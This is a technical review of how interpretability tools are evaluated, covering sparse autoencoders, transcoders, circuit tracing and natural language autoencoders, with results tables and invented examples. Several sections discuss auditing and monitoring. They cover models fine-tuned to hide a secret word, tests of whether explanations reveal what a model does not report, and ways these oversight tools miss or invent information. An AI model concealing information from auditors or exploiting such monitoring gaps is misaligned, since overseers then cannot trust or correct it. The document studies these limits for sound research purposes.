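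If the aim is to preserve the output, one could train the autoencoder to do exactly that. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error in the loss with the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs. They froze GPT-2 small and trained only the autoencoder, which had 46,080 latents and sat in the residual stream just before the attention part of layer 6. Another version also had to match the original activations at all later layers. At similar sparsity, both did much less damage than a conventional autoencoder:

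| What the autoencoder learned to match | Active latents per token | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| The output | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| The output and the later activations | 36.8 | 0.124 |

At the same rise in loss, about 0.144, the conventional autoencoder used 69.4 active latents and the output-trained one used 27.5. The output-trained autoencoder took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

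But the version trained only on the output reconstructed the activations at later layers much worse than the conventional autoencoder, even when the two had the same effect on the loss. The model was reaching similar predictions through different internal states. Two training runs with different random starting values also produced dictionaries with quite different directions. If the model has one set of features at that layer, the two dictionaries can't both be correct lists of them, however well they preserve the output.

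Matching the later activations largely fixed both problems. The errors at later layers were then close to those of the conventional autoencoder, and different runs found similar directions. But even conventional autoencoders may be less stable than this suggests. Paulo and Belrose later found that runs identical except for their random seed shared only about 30% of their features.

Lee and Heimersheim added individual directions to GPT-2's activations and found that, at similar sparsity, directions from the version trained only on the output had the weakest effect on the output of the three, although one might expect their effect to be especially strong. They suspect that these directions are spread more evenly over the whole space, most of which matters little to the model. The reconstruction errors did little harm when they were short, but the KL divergence rose sharply once they were longer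 than about 50 (two real activations are typically 82 apart). The autoencoder seems to have learned which errors the model tolerates, up to a limit.

Output training has since become a standard point of comparison. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses output-trained autoencoders as a baseline for a different method. Im and colleagues' correction network builds on the same idea, and it recovered more of the target output when they trained it on outputs than on activations. In both cases, a good output score partly results from training on that score, so it needs support from something the training did not optimize.

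### What a better reconstruction is worth

Most improvements to sparse autoencoders since then have aimed at better reconstruction for the same number of active latents. *SAEBench* tested whether better reconstruction also helps with other things people want from a dictionary, such as having one latent per concept or being able to change one fact without disturbing others, and found that it often doesn't. The clearest example was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of generality. It recovered slightly less loss than the best designs but was much better at keeping concepts separate.

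Some of these other scores also look unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in *SAEBench*. Two of them test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without affecting the rest. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. On synthetic data with known features, one of the two ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both evaluations.

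Squared error separated the autoencoders more cleanly than any other score. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is therefore the most consistent score, which is unsurprising because autoencoders are trained to minimize squared error.

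*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 sparse dictionaries for a model of astronomical data and found that reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries' directions would steer the model well. All 15 steered better than a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a simple alternative, the difference between two average activations. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

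### Random dictionaries and random models

Testing a dictionary that can't have found the model's features is one way to find out how much of a good score depends on having found them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on synthetic activations. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so they could in principle have recovered every feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs they tested explained the same fraction of the variance (FVE), 71%. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

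Real features also occur together in ways that these synthetic ones didn't, and results vary between synthetic datasets. On Chanin's dataset, which includes such correlations, the learned directions partly matched the true features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.79 between each direction and its best match.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which one part stayed random. The "frozen decoder" version had random dictionary directions that never changed, so training could only affect how the encoder used them. The "frozen encoder" version had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In the "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary directions could move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for one design at layer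 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Autoencoder | FVE | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Finding a concept means using a single latent to predict, for example, whether a review is positive; random guessing scores 0.5. Editing a fact means changing latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still predicts that Parisians speak French.

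Fully trained autoencoders reconstruct better than the random versions, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two match on all the standard scores. Across two designs and three layers in two models, the fully trained version had a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons. Even the soft-frozen decoder left 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one. Fewer comparisons showed significant differences on the other scores, with 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts.

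The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with the random start allows a direction of the form 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (anything perpendicular to it). That direction could have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, far higher than two random directions would typically have in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn. The latents may therefore have been tracking real features imperfectly, which would explain why their labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. Fully random encoder weights were a harder test, and only about 30% of those latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

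The editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. At layer 19, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the random ones between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that none of them could edit anything there. Their similar scores are therefore not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

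Korznikov and colleagues also ran the splice test. The frozen versions damaged the output modestly more than fully trained autoencoders did. The soft-frozen version did about as well as fully trained ReLU autoencoders, an older design that recovered the least loss in *SAEBench*. The splice test therefore partly distinguishes a learned dictionary from a random one, but an autoencoder can still get a respectable score with directions that stay close to random.

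A more demanding task can show a clear difference between learned and random codes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used sparse codes to match items such as statements in formal mathematics and terms in different languages. It then replaced the learned encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. The learned code performed significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random code performed worse than the original activations.

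In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the activations as usual. A randomized model has learned nothing that the autoencoder's latents could reflect.

In many settings, the autoencoders for random and trained models had similar FVE, cosine similarity and label scores. The label scores were closest for the larger models. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, the test that asks a model whether the right tokens are marked, which EleutherAI had already found to be poor at rejecting wrong ones. But the results were similar when they asked instead which passages activated the latent. The label scores did fall almost to chance when the researchers gave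 every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

A likely reason is that text is already sparse before it enters the model. Any particular word is rare, and a random network can preserve the difference between that word and others. An autoencoder can then find a latent that fires on the word. A label naming the word would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned anything.

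Heap and colleagues did find one measure that differed between trained and random models, which was how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract things. In random models, it stayed low because most latents fired on one or a few tokens. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts so badly that splicing in the reconstruction can hardly make its predictions worse.

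The FVE reliably distinguished learned dictionaries from random ones on the same model, but it often failed to distinguish a trained model from a random one. Anyone claiming that a dictionary describes what a model learned therefore needs both comparisons.

### Transcoders and replacement models

An autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the model, and the original layers still do all the computing. A transcoder replaces a feedforward layer. It is trained with the same loss, except that the target is the feedforward layer's output instead of the transcoder's own input. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their random controls on transcoders and don't assume the same gaps would appear.

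Šekrst and Geld discuss the best-known use of this idea, circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the output of several later layers. Researchers replace the model's original feedforward layers with the transcoder to create a replacement model. They can then follow how the latents influence one another as the replacement model produces an answer.

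A transcoder's output m̂ never quite equals the output m of the layer it replaces, and the errors build up from layer to layer. For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer and position:

e = m − m̂

so that m̂ + e = m

With the error terms in place, the replacement model's output on that prompt is identical to the original's. This would be true of any transcoder. If one always returned zero, the error term would be all of m and the output would still match. The subtraction guarantees the match, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is faithful. A tester can learn more by removing the error terms and running the splice test, or by measuring how much of the influence on the answer passes through the error terms, because that influence is unexplained.

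The error terms are also specific to one run. If someone changes a latent, the replacement model keeps the errors from the unchanged run, and these may be quite wrong for the new one.

Suppose, however, that the transcoder needs no error terms because it matches the layer on every text in the test. It could still be computing the answer in a different way. Anthropic published a toy model of this problem, which it calls mechanistic unfaithfulness, in 2025. The following is a simpler invented example. A layer reads two numbers: x₁ is 1 if the text is a contract, and x₂ is 1 if it mentions rent. Two neurons respond to these separately, and their sum pushes the model toward the word "landlord":

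original = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

A transcoder might use three latents instead, one for contracts without rent, one for rent without a contract, and one for rental contracts:

replacement = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | Original output | Replacement output | Active neurons in the original | Active latents in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
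| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the test texts contain only zeros and ones, the transcoder and the original model agree every time. Anyone reading the latents would conclude that the model has a special feature for rental contracts, but the model only adds two separate contributions. Training can even favour this wrong explanation. If only one latent can be active at a time, a transcoder that copies the two original neurons would output 1 for a rental contract instead of 2, while the transcoder with the invented feature gets every case right.

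An input outside the usual range reveals the difference, which more text of the same kind would never do. In the last row, turning both numbers down to 0.5 lowers the original output to 1 and the replacement's to 0. Small changes to ordinary inputs also reveal it. For a rental contract, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the original output by 0.1 and the replacement's by 0.3.

Šekrst and Geld give circuit tracing some credit because its researchers check their findings by intervening on the original model. In one traced circuit, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to use a "Texas" feature to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Predictions from a transcoder with the wrong mechanism would tend to fail such a test. But the features the researchers changed came from the transcoder, so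 the original model may still divide up the computation differently.

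## Text explanations of a single activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) includes the text explanation in the round trip by rebuilding the activation from it, whereas rebuilding an activation from a sparse code doesn't use the labels on the directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026, and other researchers have since trained them on several open models.

### From a vector to a paragraph and back

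An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is always a request to describe a vector, with a special token marking where the vector goes. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, so the verbalizer reads the activation as if it were a word. It then writes an explanation one token at a time.

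Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale each activation to length one, then multiply it by a constant before inserting it into the verbalizer. For open models, they suggest a constant near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, which makes the vector much longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged and so reaches the depth at which the verbalizer can interpret it.

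The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text. It keeps the layers up to the one the activation came from and drops the rest. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt and produces a vector r at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld explain, r is the model's state after reading a description, which isn't the state the researchers want to recover. A learned affine map therefore multiplies r by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c:

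ĥ = A r + c

### Training the two halves

Both models train to reduce the same error. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and z for the explanation,

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a sample from V(h)

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from their explanations.

The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward, because its output is a series of separate word choices and the error has no gradient with respect to them. For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. If four explanations have errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.45, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The verbalizer and R update on the same batch, and each update treats the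 other model as fixed.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

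Claude sees only the snippet, never the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports about 500,000 snippets and notes that Claude's guesses are in practice descriptions of the text. The style of these descriptions survives the later training, so the instructions Claude received probably explain much of why an NLA describes genre, context and likely next words.

The other safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start:

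reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01 in their version. The penalty makes the verbalizer less likely to produce gibberish, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward. They originally did this to limit the influence of unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B, but scaling the activations to length one has made it unnecessary. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the explanations were much better written at the same FVE.

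### What the reward leaves out

Because of the scaling, the score depends only on an activation's direction. The activation's length can still matter to the model, since later layers add their outputs to the residual stream and the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. If a model stored its confidence in the length, an explanation could misstate that confidence without losing reward.

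There is a less obvious gap, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, derive from the squared error. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that could have led to explanation z. If activations and reconstructions both have length one, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from z is

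2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The explanation therefore affects the reward only through this average. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it down to "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the best possible error is 2, the same as with no explanation. Real activations will rarely cancel out exactly, but an explanation can still convey real information about an activation and receive little or no reward.

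### How much of the vector comes back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and that the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and reached about 0.75. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, also ran the training independently on a small Qwen model, and ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, did so on a larger one.

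| Model under study | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 | ceselder |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 0.63 | Vitenko |

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. Using a finished NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

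An FVE of 0.7 still leaves a large error. In an invented example where the activations have length one and their mean has length 0.7, the variance around the mean is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. An FVE of 0.7 then leaves an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153, so the error vector is typically about 39% as long as the activation. The average cosine similarity would be 0.92, which is less impressive than it looks because a cosine of 0.745 corresponds to an FVE of 0 in this example.

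The FVE also depends on the kind of text. Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.632 on new web and chat text, the kinds used in its reinforcement learning, but only 0.304 on 456 positions from a model's reasoning about problems. Anyone who wants to use an NLA on reasoning should measure its FVE on reasoning text.

As a baseline, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to predict activations from the last 12 tokens of the original text, without an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA with an FVE of 0.65 on the same activations would therefore be hardly better than quoting those 12 tokens.

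### Do better reconstructions come with more informative text?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations with known answers to test whether training on reconstruction also improves the explanations. The evaluations cover, among other things, the properties of a text, a user's traits, and whether an assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation should reveal which.

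Scores on all five evaluations rose during training for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on text classification. It had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, but did best on four of the five.

This makes FVE a poor way to choose between NLAs for different models. Opus may have more useful information in its activations, and its verbalizer, which starts as a copy of Opus, may be better at putting that information into words. The three NLAs also had different training budgets, so it's hard to tell which of these differences matters most. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the evaluations show that the explanations contain information, but not that they contain anything a reader couldn't get from the text.

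Knowing the topic may be enough to answer many such questions, so Lek and colleagues built pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a judge model who lent the book and divided the probability it gave the right answer when given the right explanation by the probability when given the other text's explanation. The typical ratio was about 2 to 3 after the warm start and rose to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred updates, which shows that the explanations had become more specific, not only better at naming the topic.

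Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. To test whether a description identifies its activation, Chalnev turned each description back into a vector and looked for the closest match among 1,000 activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warned that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

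The warning is justified, because picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers. If the 1,000 activations come from unrelated texts, a description could supply that much by giving the genre, the topic and the last word. Chalnev also found that linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, classified the activations better than a reader of the descriptions could. The descriptions therefore lost some of the information in the activations, even though retrieval was nearly perfect.

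### When reconstruction improves but the explanations don't

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested whether longer training makes NLAs better at auditing, which often means finding out things about a model that it doesn't report. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations, using four versions of the recipe with three runs each. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the evaluations diverged:

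| What the explanation should reveal | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| When a passage from an old book was written | Declined |
| How the model solved a maths problem without writing out its reasoning | Declined |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| The age of a blog's author | Stayed flat |
| A secret word that the model had learned to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
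| A concept that the researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |

For the question about hints, the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen answered the last one wrongly, they removed the hint and asked again. A judge read the explanation and estimated whether the hint had caused the error. Unlike Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, this test depends on what the model would have done without the hint, which nobody can tell from the text.

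The maths evaluation has a weaker answer key because a judge only checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. Qwen may have used a different one.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three reasons why useful information might not appear in the explanations. One is that the activation may not contain it. This could explain the flat results, because other researchers have found that NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Even Claude Opus 4.8 had more trouble judging a blogger's age from the text than a book's period.

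A decline can't mean that the activation lacks the information, though, because the NLA's explanations included it earlier in training. More likely, the information is in the activation but contributes little to reconstruction. The verbalizer has limited space, so training may replace a remark about a book's period with something that brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original. The remaining possibility is that including the information would raise the reward, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to include it. This fits the results for the secret words and the added concepts, which kept improving with more training.

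These trends make the final FVE a bad guide to when to stop training. An auditor studying how a model solves maths problems might do better with an earlier checkpoint, even though its reconstructions are worse.

Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted summary of activations from earlier positions. In a short final phase, they also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The combined version beat the original on most evaluations. The extra layers helped most with secret words and concepts that were easiest to detect early in the model, and the summary of earlier positions helped with the period of a book. The final phase made claims about the text more accurate but made the NLA less sensitive to added concepts. Results on hint influence and blog age still didn't improve.

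The reconstructor in this version still predicts only the vector at layer 24. If the verbalizer's explanation includes a claim based on layer 12, the round trip tests that claim only insofar as it helps predict the layer 24 vector. Reconstructing several layers would make the test cover more of the verbalizer's input, but Bazzani and Mossing also tried this and saw no clear benefit on their evaluations.

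### Using an NLA on a different model

Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version of a model would be expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions but didn't study it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models on 20 versions of each model that had learned to hide a secret word.

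The NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models worked about as well on these versions as on the originals. For Qwen, the FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12. For Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The Qwen NLA failed completely on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

An unchanged FVE doesn't show that the explanation covers what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each activation, in the same units as the FVE, and found a median shift of only 0.088 for Qwen on neutral prompts. If the shift was unrelated to the NLA's existing errors, an NLA that ignored it and described the original model's activation would lose only about 0.09 in FVE, which a tester could easily overlook.

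Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving the verbalizer the difference between the two models' activations. The text named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned versions, even when the prompt never mentioned it. So the NLAs can describe at least some of what fine-tuning changed.

Transfer to a model of a different size works less well. Vitenko used linear maps to convert activations from larger Qwen models into the format of the 1.7B model and back. With the small model's NLA between the two maps, the FVE was 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text, but the maps alone reached only 0.584 and 0.686. For the 8B model, the maps lost 42% of the variance and the text another 25%.

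### The missing splice test

All of these reconstruction scores compare vectors. There appears to be no published measurement of how much a language model's output, or the value of a single neuron, changes when an NLA's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Dingeto, who audits the individual claims in NLA explanations, explicitly excludes the model's later computation from the definition of faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did put reconstructions into Claude models, but they produced them from explanations they had edited to change a rhyme, so they did not measure how well a reconstruction preserves the model's original output.

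The test itself would follow the usual splicing procedure, with the NLA's reconstruction ĥ in place of the activation h. Because ĥ only has a direction, the tester first has to give it a length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × ĥ / ‖ĥ‖

Repeating the test with the average activation length for that layer would show how much copying the original length helps.

Splicing at every position would be a severe test, but it would require about 500,000 tokens of explanation for a passage of 1,000 tokens. Splicing only at the last position requires about 500 tokens but is a lenient test. Splicing at the last 20 positions, which requires about 10,000 tokens, might be a reasonable compromise.

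*SharedSAE* already reports the FVE, the loss recovered and the KL divergence side by side for sparse autoencoders, and the same could work here. As the baseline for the loss recovered, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends the mean activation because it already contains what most activations share, leaving the reconstruction to supply what is specific to the token. The KL divergence can use the same baseline. Some invented results show why the test needs other comparisons too:

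| What replaces the activation | KL divergence from the original output | Share of the mean's damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 0 | 100% |
| Reconstruction from the NLA's explanation | 0.4 | 84% |
| Reconstruction from the last 12 tokens | 0.5 | 80% |
| Reconstruction from an explanation of another position in the same document | 1.9 | 24% |
| The mean activation | 2.5 | 0% |

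Despite reaching 84%, the explanation adds little to a short quotation, since the last 12 tokens do nearly as well. The comparison with another position shows that it does contribute much more than the document's topic.

The tester should also splice in random errors that have the same length as the NLA's errors and resemble real differences between activations. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* used uniformly random errors as its baseline, which overstated the problem. It found that sparse autoencoders' reconstructions changed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as those random errors did.

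To test single neurons, the tester could choose some in later layers that fire in the original run and some that don't, then compare their values before and after the splice. An error 39% as long as the activation, as in the invented example above, could easily stop some of them from firing. Suppose one neuron responds to rental contracts, and the explanation reads "formal legal text about a tenancy". If the neuron stops firing after the splice, either the explanation left out a detail the neuron responds to or the reconstructor failed to turn the words into the right vector. Adding the missing detail to the explanation by hand and running the reconstructor again could help to tell which.

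## False claims in explanations that reconstruct well

An NLA's explanation may contain a dozen claims, but it gets a single reconstruction score. Suppose that one of the claims is "the landlord is Mr Shaw", although the text never names the landlord. Let z be the explanation, R(z) the vector that the reconstructor produces from it, and z′ the same explanation with "Shaw" changed to "Patel". If R(z′) = R(z), then

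‖h − R(z′)‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

and both explanations get the same score. This would be true even if one of the names were right. Training on the score therefore does little to stop the verbalizer from inventing names, except that the words take up space.

In practice, changing a word nearly always moves the rebuilt vector a little. How much a false claim costs is therefore something to measure.

### Changing one claim at a time

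Dingeto has a language model change one claim to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation alone, and then runs the reconstructor on both versions. With r̃ for Dingeto's rescaled cosine, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,

grounding of claim c = r̃(original explanation) − r̃(explanation with only c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if this drop is larger than a threshold, such as 0.05.

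In an invented example, the text is "The tenant shall pay the rent to the landlord on the first day of each month", and the explanation of the activation at the last word is "A clause from a lease requires the tenant to pay a deposit to Mr Shaw on the first of each month." The explanation scores 0.84.

| Claim | Changed to | New score | Drop | Grounded? | True of the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
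| It is from a lease | an insurance policy | 0.62 | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| Payment is due on the first | the tenth | 0.83 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| The payment is a deposit | a fine | 0.74 | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| The landlord is Mr Shaw | Mr Patel | 0.84 | 0.00 | No | No |

The score of 0.84 is some evidence that the text is from a lease, but it is no evidence about the date or the name. The reconstructor depends on the word "deposit", although the text is about rent. Perhaps "deposit" is close enough to be useful, since tenants owe both. It could also be a private code of the kind Dingeto found in experiments on synthetic stories. Changing "deposit" to "rent" would be a sensible extra check, because a higher score would mean that the false word had lowered the original score.

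The edits need checking. If an edit replaces "Mr Shaw on the first of each month" with "an insurer after an accident", the score will probably fall because of the other changes, not the name. One model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time, and its oversized edits inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The published results use Gemma-4-12B, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

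In July 2026, Dingeto applied the audit to the NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The explanations had an average r̃ of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims as salient, and only 2.1% of them were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Edits that carried no grounding signal rarely changed the score by more than 0.017, so even the 0.02 threshold was above the noise.

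Dingeto warns that 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition probably explains some of this. If an explanation mentions a tenant, a landlord and a lease, any two of them still indicate the subject when the third is changed. This fits another of Dingeto's tests, in which masking all the content words in the explanations cut the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while masking the function words cut it only to 0.72. The reconstructor depends on the content words as a group, even though it rarely depends much on a single specific claim.

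Many specific facts may also be missing from the activation. Linear probes at a single position recovered them with about 6% chance-corrected accuracy, compared with 18% for the gist of the text. A few of the missing facts appeared at a later layer. For 316 false claims whose right answer was a single token, Dingeto checked whether the model's own unembedding ranked that token in its top 50. It did for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% at layer 27. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences will therefore often have to guess.

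Training the verbalizer directly on a grounding score didn't make its claims better grounded. Dingeto tried two ways of doing this, and both raised the score, but the grounded share in the separate audit of individual claims stayed at 2.0 to 2.5%. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward measured. Choosing the most truthful of five sampled explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

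### Starting from false summaries

If false claims hurt reconstruction so little, an NLA that begins training with false explanations might keep producing them. Zhang and Turner tested this in July 2026 by changing the warm start, in which the NLA learns from summaries that Claude writes. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. An unmodified run reached an FVE of 0.70.

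They first checked whether training would remove material that was merely irrelevant. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and after the warm start the verbalizer added it to every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 iterations, or about 12% of the training. This makes sense, because a sentence that is the same in every explanation can't help distinguish one activation from another, and it uses part of a 150-token limit.

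In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was almost as easy to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 did. One of these was about Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

For the main experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, nearly as high as the ordinary NLA's. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the term differently.

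| Summaries used in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA lost only 0.02 in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. But 92.4% of the ordinary NLA's claims were implausible too, so the gap between them is smaller than one might expect.

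The false summaries were still related to the texts. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude falsely wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, which still suggests a text about a traditional craft. Claude also correctly gave "wheat" as the last word, as it nearly always did with last words, even when everything around them was invented.

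Reconstruction seems to depend heavily on the description of the final token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examined explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 12B, which almost always have three short paragraphs. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and explains the surrounding text, and the third describes the final token. Removing the third paragraph increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the first two together. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 iterations, compared with 780 for a full run.

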